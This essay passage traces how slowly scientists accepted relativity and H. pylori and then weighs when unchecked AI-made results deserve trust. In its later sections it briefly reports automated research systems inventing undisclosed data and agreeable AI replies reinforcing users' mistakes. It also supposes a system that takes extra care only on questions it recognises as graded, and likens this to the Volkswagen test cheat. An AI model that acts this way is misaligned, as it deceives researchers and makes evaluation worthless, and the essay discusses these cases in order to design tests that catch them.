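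Astronomers could see stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. *Relativity and eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980) covers the early attempts and the British expeditions of May 1919, which Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson organised. The best telescope in Brazil gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, and the one on the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, gave 1.61. Another telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian figure, but its images were blurred and the astronomers set that result aside.

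The announcement made Einstein world-famous. Eddington had been convinced of the theory before he left, and some physicists have since suspected that the astronomers exaggerated how well their results agreed with it. Dislike of the theory could also distort results. The American astronomer Heber Curtis found that one photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse agreed very well with Einstein, but he averaged it with another plate that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

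In 1923 William Campbell of California's Lick Observatory announced that better measurements, from a 1922 eclipse in Australia, confirmed the bending of starlight. He and several colleagues had begun as sceptics and never mastered the mathematics. Critics then attacked their results, and the astronomers came to defend relativity as they defended their own work.

The eclipse made Einstein's theory impossible to ignore. But Brush finds that most physicists gave it little or no extra credit for predicting the result in advance, and that experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain the orbit with Newton's laws and had found nothing plausible, so a better rival explanation seemed unlikely to turn up. Nobody had made a comparable effort to explain the bending of light, and only in 1929 could the astronomer Robert Trumpler say that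 no other theory accounted for the measured values.

General relativity was still not well enough established to win Einstein a Nobel Prize. He received the physics prize for 1921 for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a material. The eclipse had made relativity famous by then, so the committee almost certainly knew about it.

Interest in general relativity declined after the 1920s. Physicists had no new convincing tests, and they had far more to do in quantum mechanics. Brush suspects that many accepted the theory only vaguely, because they had no use for it. In the Soviet Union, most physicists avoided the question in the 1920s because a finite universe seemed to contradict Marxist philosophy.

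The third prediction remained in doubt until 1960, when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested it inside a building at Harvard. They sent gamma rays through a height of 22.5 metres, over which the expected change in frequency is about 2.5 parts in a thousand trillion. They could measure this only because Rudolf Mössbauer had recently discovered how to produce gamma rays of almost exactly one frequency. Their result agreed with Einstein's prediction to within about 10%. By then astronomers were also beginning to need general relativity for their models of the universe.

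### Helicobacter pylori, 1983 to 1994

Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or upper intestine. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a tissue sample from an inflamed stomach. Others had seen such bacteria since the 1890s, but most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for anything to live there permanently.

Warren had tools that earlier observers lacked. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, stresses the flexible endoscope, a tube with glass fibres that lets doctors look inside the stomach and take samples, which became standard only in the 1970s. Warren's younger colleague Barry Marshall and the hospital laboratory failed more than 30 times to grow the bacteria, partly because the staff threw the dishes away after two days. In April 1982 they left a dish in the incubator over Easter and found colonies after five days.

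That year Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients. All 13 who had ulcers in the upper intestine also had the bacterium. Marshall submitted the result to an Australian conference, which rejected it but accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. He and Warren described the bacteria in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, in 1983 and published the full study there in 1984. They wrote that this kind of study could not prove cause and effect.

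Other researchers soon accepted that the bacteria existed, because anyone with the right stain and enough patience could see and grow them. They were much less willing to believe that the bacteria caused ulcers. The microbiologist Martin Blaser thought Marshall was "a madman" on hearing him speak in 1983, though Blaser later became a leading researcher on the bacterium.

Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, explains both the claim's rejection and its later acceptance by how well it fitted with specialists' other beliefs. In 1983 it contradicted the belief that the stomach is sterile. It also competed with the theory that excess acid causes ulcers, which had strong support because acid-reducing drugs healed them. Marshall had started training in stomach diseases only in 1981 and had fewer beliefs to give up. His manner may not have helped. Walter Peterson, a sceptic, told Good Morning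 America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

To show that a microbe causes a disease, researchers traditionally infect a healthy animal with it. Marshall tried this with pigs and failed. In July 1984, according to Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, he drank a broth full of the bacteria himself. He fell ill within about a week, and a tissue sample showed that his stomach was inflamed. He never had an ulcer, and the experiment showed only that the bacteria could inflame one man's stomach. Popular accounts often exaggerate this result. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, says he developed ulcers, and American Museum of Natural History's *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"* credits him with proving that antibiotics cure them.

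Better evidence had to come from patients who already had ulcers. If the bacteria were the cause, killing them should stop the ulcers from coming back.

| Trial | Ulcers that returned |
|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues, Perth, 1985–87 | 84% of patients who still had the bacteria, 21% of those who did not |
| Hentschel and colleagues, Austria, published 1993 | 85% of patients given only an acid-reducing drug, 2% of those also given antibiotics |

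The Perth trial left two doubts. Its researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments, but the table compares those who lost the infection with those who kept it, and these groups might have differed in other ways. The most effective treatment included bismuth, which may protect the stomach lining as well as kill bacteria. The Austrian researchers removed the second doubt by leaving bismuth out. In an American trial published in 1992, David Graham and colleagues had also found that ulcers usually returned in patients who were still infected.

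In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori. The panel called the drop in ulcer recurrence after treatment the strongest evidence that the bacteria help cause the disease.

### Was a decade unreasonable?

Kimball Atwood, an American physician, has argued since 2004 that medicine took about as long as it should have to accept *Helicobacter pylori* as a cause of ulcers. He points out in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that the acid theory rested on real data. Drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Antibiotics have side effects, and different bacteria respond to different antibiotics, so doctors needed to know what they were treating.

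The length of the trials supports him. The Perth trial began in April 1985 and had to follow patients for a year after treatment, and its results were published in 1988. A second trial that answers an objection to the first can easily take just as long. Two such trials in a row account for more than half of the eleven years from 1983 to 1994. But researchers could have run several trials at once, and a bismuth-free trial in 1985 might have saved some years.

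Atwood is also troubled by the case of John Lykoudis, a family doctor in Greece who concluded in 1958 that an infection causes ulcers and began to treat patients with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 the Greek government refused his request to test the treatment on 50 patients and compare them with 50 who received the usual care. The Athens Medical Association fined him the next year.

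Lykoudis never identified a bacterium, and nobody can check his results now because his notes don't record how each patient fared. Officials had little reason to believe him, but a trial with 100 patients could have shown whether he was right. They were unwilling to collect evidence, whereas researchers in the 1980s were collecting it.

The NIH report did not immediately change what doctors prescribed. Thagard notes that practising doctors had little time to read journals, and the familiar drugs already made most patients feel better. The new treatment could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea. *Delayed Gratification* (Tanenbaum, 2005), written more than twenty years after the discovery, reports that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics to ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

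### Where the years went

The table divides each lag into three parts. In the relativity rows, all the periods start at publication and overlap, because many physicists accepted relativity before the best evidence existed.

| | Gathering evidence | Persuading experts | Changing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 54 years (1912–1966) | 2 years (1966–1968) | A few years (to the early 1970s) |
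| Special relativity | About 27 years (1905 to the early 1930s) | About 5 years in Germany, more than 40 in France | About 30 years (to the mid-1930s) |
| General relativity | 8 years to a confirmed eclipse result (1915–1923), 45 to a good redshift test (1960) | About 14 years (to the late 1920s) | About 45 years (to around 1960) |
| *H. pylori* and ulcers | 10 years (1983–1993) | 1 year (1993–1994) | 10 years or more (from 1994) |

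The boundary between the first two columns depends on when the evidence is judged to have been good enough. The drift row assumes that geologists needed the sea-floor test. Someone who thinks du Toit's 1937 book should have convinced them would count 25 years of gathering evidence and 31 of persuading. Likewise, if the Perth trial was enough to establish the cause of ulcers, researchers had the evidence after five years and took another six to agree. The later dates seem fairer in both cases, because the earlier evidence left serious alternatives open, but the choice changes how much of the delay is attributed to slow research rather than to stubborn scientists.

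In the ulcer row, "changing practice" means a change in what doctors prescribed, while in the other rows it means a change in which theory researchers used in their own work. The last ulcer figure is especially rough because Tanenbaum gives no year by which most doctors had switched.

Acceptance also has no single date. A year after the NIH panel reported, a doctor was still arguing in *The Lancet* that *H. pylori* might accompany ulcers without causing them. A German physicist could reasonably have called special relativity accepted in 1911, but most French physicists would not agree for another forty years.

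## Whether slow acceptance was a mistake

While specialists argued about *Helicobacter pylori* between 1983 and 1994, many patients kept taking acid-reducing drugs for recurring ulcers. A short course of antibiotics could have cured most of them. Cases like this suggest that delays in accepting discoveries are wasteful and that scientists should learn to agree faster. That conclusion depends on three premises: scientists resist new ideas for bad reasons, this resistance often delays the acceptance of true ideas for a long time, and quicker agreement would bring scientists closer to the truth.

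Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of the argument in *Faster Than Science*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He compares scientists with an ideal reasoner, who changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence justifies. Scientists also respond to other things, such as how many colleagues have changed their minds, and it takes extra evidence to undo each unjustified change. In many fields, he writes, debates "drag on for decades after they should have been settled" because one side holds the powerful positions and keeps demanding more proof. But the example he has in mind is the debate over evolutionary psychology, which explains human behaviour by natural selection. Experts still dispute much of that field, so the example can't show that the slower side was wrong.

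### Do opponents have to die first?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If that were literally true, scientists could not accept discoveries faster than one generation replaces another, even with better evidence.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in 1978 by examining what British scientists wrote about evolution in the ten years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The sample was 78 scientists, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how soon they accepted it. The few who still rejected it were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Planck's remark therefore fits the last opponents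 of evolution, but not how the theory gained acceptance.

In a 1988 study of 96 North American earth scientists, Peter Messeri found that senior scientists were the first to accept that continents move, the opposite of what Planck would predict. He used their publications to date each conversion. Those who converted by 1963, when the idea was still unpopular, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists were quicker to convert only after opinion began to turn in 1966. Messeri's explanation is that backing an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Few people converted early, so the averages for those years are rough.

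Messeri also points out that Planck's experience was a poor example. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, which other physicists accepted after little more than ten years. Ludwig Boltzmann, who did much to persuade them, was 14 years older than Planck.

Evolution and plate tectonics were revolutions, and the evidence for a revolution can become too strong to ignore. Established scientists may have more influence over ordinary research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying mid-career with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published about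 9% more. Newcomers wrote most of the extra papers, which drew on more recent research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Some outsiders with good ideas had evidently stayed away. But the stars can't have blocked many of them directly, because only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels in their last five years, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous expert. In MIT News, Azoulay suggests that successful scientists may come to discount outside ideas "too quickly and for too long". But the study doesn't show that the stars were wrong. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's existing questions, and their papers did not overturn earlier results.

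Machine learning changed direction in 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed that deep neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 researchers who had been active in the field's top venues during the previous decade. Here too, successful researchers were slower to take up the new methods, as were members of established teams. Researchers who stuck to their old topics published more papers, but after the shift those papers had less impact.

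Researchers who were slow to adopt deep networks may have had good reasons. Before 2012 most of the field considered these networks impractical because they needed too much computing power, and this was largely true until researchers learned to run them on graphics chips. That was a good reason to ignore them in 2008, but it no longer applied by 2016. Even then, a productive researcher who took the time to learn a new method would have published fewer papers.

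A far larger study seems to support Planck. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Steimer (2026) reports that Haochuan Cui, James Evans and colleagues studied 12.5 million researchers. As researchers got older, they wrote fewer "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the work they built on. The average age of the references in their papers rose by about a month for each year of their careers.

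Larrègue and Gingras dispute the measure in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026). The index takes the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides the result by the number that cite the paper or its references. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 and count as disruptive if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and one does. By this standard, 57.5% of Iraq's papers and 56% of Nigeria's were disruptive, compared with 26.9% of China's, even though researchers in all three countries had careers of similar length. The score probably reflects citation habits more than new ideas. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior authors cite more old work but keep up with the newest literature as well as their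 junior colleagues do.

Age is therefore a weak explanation for resistance. Status and investment in older methods explain it better, but knowing why scientists were slow doesn't settle whether the evidence at the time should have convinced them.

### Papers that nobody noticed

Powerful opponents can delay a true idea. In the 1940s the biochemist Rudolf Schoenheimer argued that the body constantly breaks down and replaces its proteins. *Novel processes and metrics for a scientific evaluation* (2017) reports that biologists took more than 30 years to accept this, partly because the Nobel laureate Jacques Monod believed that proteins are stable once formed.

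To find out how common such delays are, researchers have searched citation records for papers that attracted attention late. Anthony van Raan named these papers Sleeping Beauties in 2004. He measured how long a paper went with few or no citations, its citation rate during that period and its citation rate afterwards. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found about 4.3 million medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Only 5,247 of them, about 0.12%, averaged at least five a year over the next five years.

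In the most recent data, the number of Sleeping Beauties fell with the cube of the length of their sleep, so ten-year sleepers were about an eighth as common as five-year ones. Van Raan's 2004 study, which covered all disciplines, found a similar pattern, with an exponent of 2.7 instead of 3.

These counts depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by comparing each paper's yearly citations with a straight line rising to the same peak. For every year up to the peak, they subtract the actual number of citations from the line's value, divide by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then ten in year 10, the line runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, so the score is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If the ten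 citations had not come until year 20, the score would have been 95. A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year scores zero.

The scores across 22 million papers ranged from low to extremely high, with no gap separating Sleeping Beauties from normal papers. Many of the top-scoring papers were recognized only after more than 50 years. Delayed recognition is therefore less exceptional than the earlier counts implied, although the vast majority of papers still had low scores.

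Scientists can neglect a paper without resisting it. Ke and colleagues found that many top Sleeping Beauties became important outside the discipline in which they were published. One of them is a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on principal components, a way of summarising many measurements with a few. Its citations surged only after more than a century, probably because few people needed the method before they had computers and large data sets. Citation counts can also fail to show resistance, since critics cite the papers they attack.

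The average paper may be the wrong comparison, because the most important ideas could take longest to catch on. In *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2021) found that papers combining unusual sources were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to become disruptive, but their disruption scores took ten years or more to settle. Some of that delay comes from how the score is calculated. Lin and colleagues explain that early readers tend to cite a new paper together with its sources, while later readers tend to cite it alone, so its score can rise over time even if nobody's opinion of the paper changes.

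### Claims that deserved their doubters

Studies of neglected papers and histories of famous lags share another weakness, which is that both start from ideas that succeeded. Bornmann and Marx cite a warning from marketing research that nobody can work out what leads to success by looking only at survivors. People remember the resistance to Wegener because he was right that continents move. Judging whether scientists are too sceptical also requires counting the times their scepticism was justified.

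| Claim | Announced | Most experts had rejected it by | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays, a new kind of radiation | Early 1903 | Late 1904 | A visitor secretly removed part of the apparatus, and the observers still reported seeing the rays |
| Polywater, a thick, syrupy form of water | 1962 | 1973 | Chemical analysis found impurities |
| Cold fusion, nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature | March 1989 | November 1989 | Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and a US government panel found the evidence unconvincing |
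| LK-99, a superconductor that works at room temperature | July 2023 | August 2023 | Pure samples did not superconduct, and an impurity explained the sudden drop in resistance |

How long each claim took to reject depended mostly on how easily others could test it. Chemists could make polywater only in tiny amounts, inside tubes about as thin as a hair, which made it very hard to analyse. Polywater took eleven years to discredit, as long as *H. pylori* took to win acceptance. LK-99 needed only common ingredients and a furnace, so laboratories around the world had made their own samples within days.

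Scientists believed in N-rays, which do not exist, for longer than they had to. René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, claimed to detect the rays by judging by eye whether a faint spark or glowing screen had become brighter. More than a hundred scientists went on to publish about 300 papers on them. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, removed a prism that the experiment could not work without. Blondlot's team still reported the same readings. The test took minutes, and anyone who worked on the rays could have tried something like it a year earlier. Scientists were too slow to test the claim, and accepting it faster would have led them further from the truth.

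Like Wegener's, these four cases are famous, so they can't show how often doubt is justified. Nobody keeps a full list of revolutionary claims that failed. But if only one revolutionary claim in twenty is true, scientists who believed every one on first hearing would be wrong 95% of the time. A low base rate fills journals with false results for the same reason.

Yudkowsky could reply that a serious scientist's proposal is much better than a random guess. Suppose the truth is one of about four billion possible equations. Raising the right one to a 10% probability takes about 29 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and going from 10% to 90% takes only about six more. A scientist who has good grounds for taking one equation seriously therefore already has most of the evidence she needs, but her colleagues can't see whether she has it. Martin Fleischmann, one of the two chemists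 who announced cold fusion, was a distinguished electrochemist, and his reputation made the claim look better than it was.

Quick acceptance can also spread the mistakes in an idea that is partly right. The physicist James Trefil notes that plate tectonics was not the theory Wegener proposed. Wegener's version implied, for example, that the average height of the continents would increase over time, which is false. Geologists who adopted his whole theory in 1915 would have had to give up parts of it later. Once good data arrived in the 1960s, geologists changed their minds in less than five years.

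### When quick agreement spreads a mistake

Even if every scientist responds sensibly to the evidence, a community can settle on the wrong answer by agreeing too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in a 2010 paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*.

In his model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the one that looks better to them, sees how often it succeeds and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. They all then update their beliefs and choose again. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees the unlucky results, they may all abandon the method, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake.

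A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the usual treatment for a disease works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 60%, but doctors don't know this yet. Four clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients. If they pool their results and give up when fewer than 20 of the 40 patients recover, all four have about a 7% chance of abandoning the better treatment. If each clinic sees only its own results and gives up when fewer than five of its ten patients recover, each has a 17% chance of making that mistake, but the chance that all four make it is less than 0.1%. At least one clinic almost always continues, and it can eventually persuade the others.

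Keeping the four clinics separate has a drawback, because there is about an even chance that at least one will go back to the worse treatment for a while. Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Scientists who each heard from only two neighbours found the better method more often than scientists who all heard from one another, but took longer to agree.

He also found that stubborn scientists could provide the same protection, because people with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after a few bad results. Combining stubbornness with poor communication was harmful, since the scientists might never agree. Resistance may therefore be useful, but in the model it helps only when scientists keep testing an unpopular idea, as Barry Marshall did. Opponents who refuse to look at the idea don't provide this benefit, because they produce no new data.

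Zollman illustrated the model with ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but his method did not show bacteria well. On the usual account, this widely read study led researchers to drop the bacterial explanation for about 30 years. If fewer of them had heard about it, or some had been more stubborn, someone might have found *H. pylori* sooner.

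Two later papers weaken the case for slowing communication. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran this kind of model with many settings. They found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the two methods are almost equally good, each scientist collects little data and the community is small. With easier problems, nearly every community finds the better method, and those that share everything find it sooner. More data makes misleading results less likely. If each of the clinics treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results would mislead them all would fall from 7% to less than one in 10,000.

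In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann used computer-assisted text analysis to study what doctors had written about the causes of ulcers in the ten years before Palmer's paper. They concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial explanation before he published, so his study can't have been the main reason. They also doubt that historians will easily find other cases in which too much communication misled a field.

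Zollman's model still shows that faster agreement doesn't guarantee more truth. It gives scientists little reason to hide results from one another, but good reason to make sure somebody keeps testing an idea most of them have abandoned.

### Will AI-made results wait as long?

The long delays of the past are a poor guide to how quickly experts will accept results that come with their evidence. Geologists had no decisive test for 54 of the 56 years between Wegener's first paper and plate tectonics. Mathematicians had a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day they heard of it, and had checked it by the next day. Accepting it was easy because they had long expected the hypothesis to be true. But they also accepted the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture within weeks, although most had believed the conjecture. When anyone can check the evidence, experts seem to give up a wrong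 belief quickly, as geologists did in the 1960s.

An AI-made claim about the cause of a disease would be more like the claim about ulcers. However quickly an AI system proposed the right bacterium, doctors would still need a year to see whose ulcers came back. Specialists would be right to doubt the claim during that year.

The evidence on status suggests that some human resistance will also survive. An AI system has no career to protect and no reason to fear a famous expert, but the people who decide what it works on, fund the follow-up and review the results do have careers. An AI-made theory might make their expertise less valuable, as deep learning did for many researchers. French physicists ignored relativity for decades even though they had much the same evidence as their German colleagues, and more evidence alone might not have changed that.

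Critics could shorten disputes by using AI tools to look for a test that a false claim would fail, as Wood did on his visit, and could do this in a day. But supporters could use the same tools to produce 300 papers within a week in favour of another false discovery like N-rays. Those papers would not help settle the question if they all relied on the same unreliable measurement.

Disagreement may also become less varied. The study of 41 million papers that found a narrower range of topics in AI-assisted research also found 22% less engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago. In Zollman's model, less communication between scientists can protect a community from a shared mistake, but only if some of them keep testing different ideas. If critics in a thousand laboratories consult the same AI model, they may all dismiss a true claim for the same mistaken reason, even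 if they never speak to each other.

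## When trust in an unchecked result is warranted

Scientists usually accept or dismiss claims without checking them themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles live. None of them could have done all the work, and some did not know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. If people may believe only what they personally have the evidence for, nobody was entitled to believe this result, including the people who published it. Hardwig concludes that a person can be justified in believing something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

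Whether to trust an unchecked result depends on its source. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that relying on a colleague means relying on her character as well as her data. She has to be competent, careful and honest, and know the limits of her own competence. Trust in her is warranted if there is good reason to think she has these qualities.

Researchers already extend similar trust to AI-made results. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games whose players share entangled particles, and left a stronger version open. When OpenAI produced a proof of the stronger version, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", though he had yet to digest the argument. It was reasonable for him to rely on a report of a check, because anyone can rerun a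 Lean check and a false report would soon embarrass the company. It would have been much less reasonable to trust the proof only because the AI system sounded sure.

### Which grounds can an AI system supply?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge their arguments directly. She can watch how well each answers the other's objections and find out whether other experts agree. She can also check each expert's credentials, what each has to gain, and how often each has been right before.

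Mathematicians judge one another in much the same way. On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the president of the American Mathematical Society blogged about another mathematician's proof of the generalized version. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doubted the second proof because of rumours about that mathematician's earlier claims, while admitting they had never met. Persiflage also objected to the president's post because readers could take it as an endorsement. Such doubts can be unfair to someone with a correct proof, but they help people with little time decide what to read first.

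An AI system makes the first of Goldman's tests almost useless, because it can immediately answer every objection in good prose, whether it is right or wrong. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite experiments on personal advice in which agreeable AI replies left people more convinced that they had been right. They warn that something similar could happen in research if a chatbot elaborates a tentative idea and the researcher then treats the elaboration as established.

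Credentials carry over better, because people who know a field can test a system and publish its score. The company that trains the system has an interest in protecting its reputation, and it chooses which results to announce. As for honesty, the automated research systems that Luo and colleagues audited sometimes invented data without disclosing it. Nobody can discipline a model the way a university can dismiss a scientist for doing that, so readers have to hold the company or researcher who publishes its results responsible.

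Hardwig's last quality, knowing one's own limits, may be easier to establish for a machine than for a person. Developers can ask a system to give a probability that each of several thousand answers is correct, then check whether the answers it rated at 90% are right nine times in ten.

Torsten Wilholt's *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) adds a reason for trust that depends less on individual character. Every method has to balance false alarms against missed effects, and the right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. A researcher who worries most about missing a danger will report effects that a colleague more worried about false alarms would not. Fields therefore settle on shared conventions, such as the 5% threshold for statistical significance, so that readers can rely on a stranger's result without knowing how the stranger weighs the two mistakes.

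An AI system can follow the 5% significance threshold exactly and still mislead people if it tests 1,000 useless ideas overnight and reports only the 50 or so that reach significance.

Nobody can follow every step of a large computer simulation, so in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose trusting its results if the process behind them is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Researchers can look for evidence of reliability by testing the program against its equations and against measurements, and by changing the assumptions slightly to see whether the results hold. They can also draw on the history of similar simulations and on experts' judgement.

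A weather model does well on all of these. Its designers know which equations it should solve, and forecasters compare it with the real weather every day. Researchers can ask a large language model the same question in several ways and count its successes, but they have no equations for what it should compute. The case for trusting its unchecked answers therefore rests mainly on its track record.

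### A machine with a perfect record

Suppose a machine has answered thousands of scientific questions, and every answer anyone has checked was right. It now gives an answer nobody can check.

A machine's record on checked answers can put an upper limit on its error rate, by the same rule that applies to rare side effects. Few human experts have a record that allows such a precise estimate. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all right, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a machine that was wrong 1% of the time would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors.

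But the limit applies only to answers like those in the sample, all of which somebody could check. Suppose the machine gets one in 1,000 checkable answers wrong and one in five uncheckable ones. It would pass 300 checks without an error about three times in four, and its next uncheckable answer would still have a 20% chance of being wrong.

OpenAI's October release has the same problem. About 156 of its 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. If experts confirmed that all 156 prove what they are supposed to, the error rate for results of that kind would probably be below 2%. Readers would still know little about the other 216. These may lack a Lean proof because they use mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean, or because an attempt to write one exposed a gap. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent results and recorded a Lean version of the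 main theorem for only 19. The three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts (0.4%) include only the fatal errors that were found within a day, so they don't establish the overall error rate.

Checkers can narrow this gap by sorting the answers by difficulty. If the machine answered 100 easy, 100 moderate and 100 hard questions correctly, trusting an answer they can't check is a smaller leap than if all 300 questions had been easy. If it missed no easy questions, one moderate one and four hard ones, the increase in errors with difficulty is a warning, even though 98% of the answers were right.

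People can also wait until a result becomes checkable. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the predicted day. Similarly, mathematicians may find a way to check a machine's answer a month after the machine gives it. The machine's record on answers that nobody could check at first is evidence about how far to trust its other unchecked answers, though that record will still favour the questions that people settle soonest.

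Checked results are a poor guide to unchecked ones if the machine behaves differently when someone is checking. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, so their test passes were worthless as evidence of how they normally ran. An AI system could show the same pattern without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded extra care on the kinds of questions people grade.

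If testers choose which answers to check only after the machine has given them, it can't prepare for the check. But it may still recognise a question whose answer nobody can check. Testers can counter this by mixing in questions that only look uncheckable, such as a theorem whose only proof is unpublished.

If the machine passed all these tests, a scientist could reasonably trust its unchecked answer about as much as one from an excellent colleague working slightly outside her specialty. Without these tests, a perfect record is mainly a reason to trust the machine's next answer to an easy question.

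### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Scientists could also ask other AI systems whether the answer is right, though this helps less if the systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of all claims are true, and an AI checker passes every true claim but also one false claim in five. Five such checkers might make unrelated mistakes, or they might share a blind spot. In the second case, 15% of false claims contain a kind of error that none of the five can detect, and each checker independently misses about 6% of the rest, so each still passes one false claim in five overall.

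| | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that a claim is true if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 83% |
| Five with unrelated mistakes | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| Five with a shared blind spot | 15% | 87% |

When the checkers share a blind spot, the last four add only about four percentage points. Averaging *n* related measurements is worth as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two. In this example the correlation is about 0.7, so five checkers are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

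Goldman makes the same point about people. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for what he says, because they would agree whether or not he was right. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if he were wrong.

AI models are likely to make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. According to Ma, unreliable papers can contaminate AI training data. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, seven models all missed the same nine errors. Celik and Al-Hashimi conclude that agreement among AI models is not independent verification.

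That is too strong as a general rule, since even the five checkers with a blind spot caught a quarter of the false claims one checker let through. But it is a sensible default until somebody measures how often the models fail together. Researchers can measure this by giving every model the same flawed papers and counting the errors they all miss. They can also add a check that would fail for different reasons, such as a laboratory measurement, a Lean kernel or a mathematician's separate proof.

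### How far an error can travel

Critics of fast discovery are worried about more than individual mistakes. *Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* warns of "epistemic pollution", a state in which nobody can tell valid claims from invalid ones. The argument that unchecked results would lead there has four premises:

1. Researchers build on results before anyone has checked them.
2. Some of those results are wrong, and the errors pass into whatever rests on them.
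3. Readers can't tell the affected results from the sound ones.
4. Readers who can't tell them apart have to discount everything, including results that deserve their trust.

If a result depends on 20 others, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Chance that each earlier result is right | All right, if there are 5 | If there are 20 | If there are 100 |
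|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that errors in the earlier results are unrelated. If all 20 results rest on one method, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all are right is 99% instead of 82%. Correlated errors therefore make a long chain of results more likely to be entirely right, even though they make agreement between checkers less informative.

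The 82% is the chance that every support holds. If the reasoning from the supports is sound, the conclusion is at least that likely to be true, because it can be true even if one of them fails.

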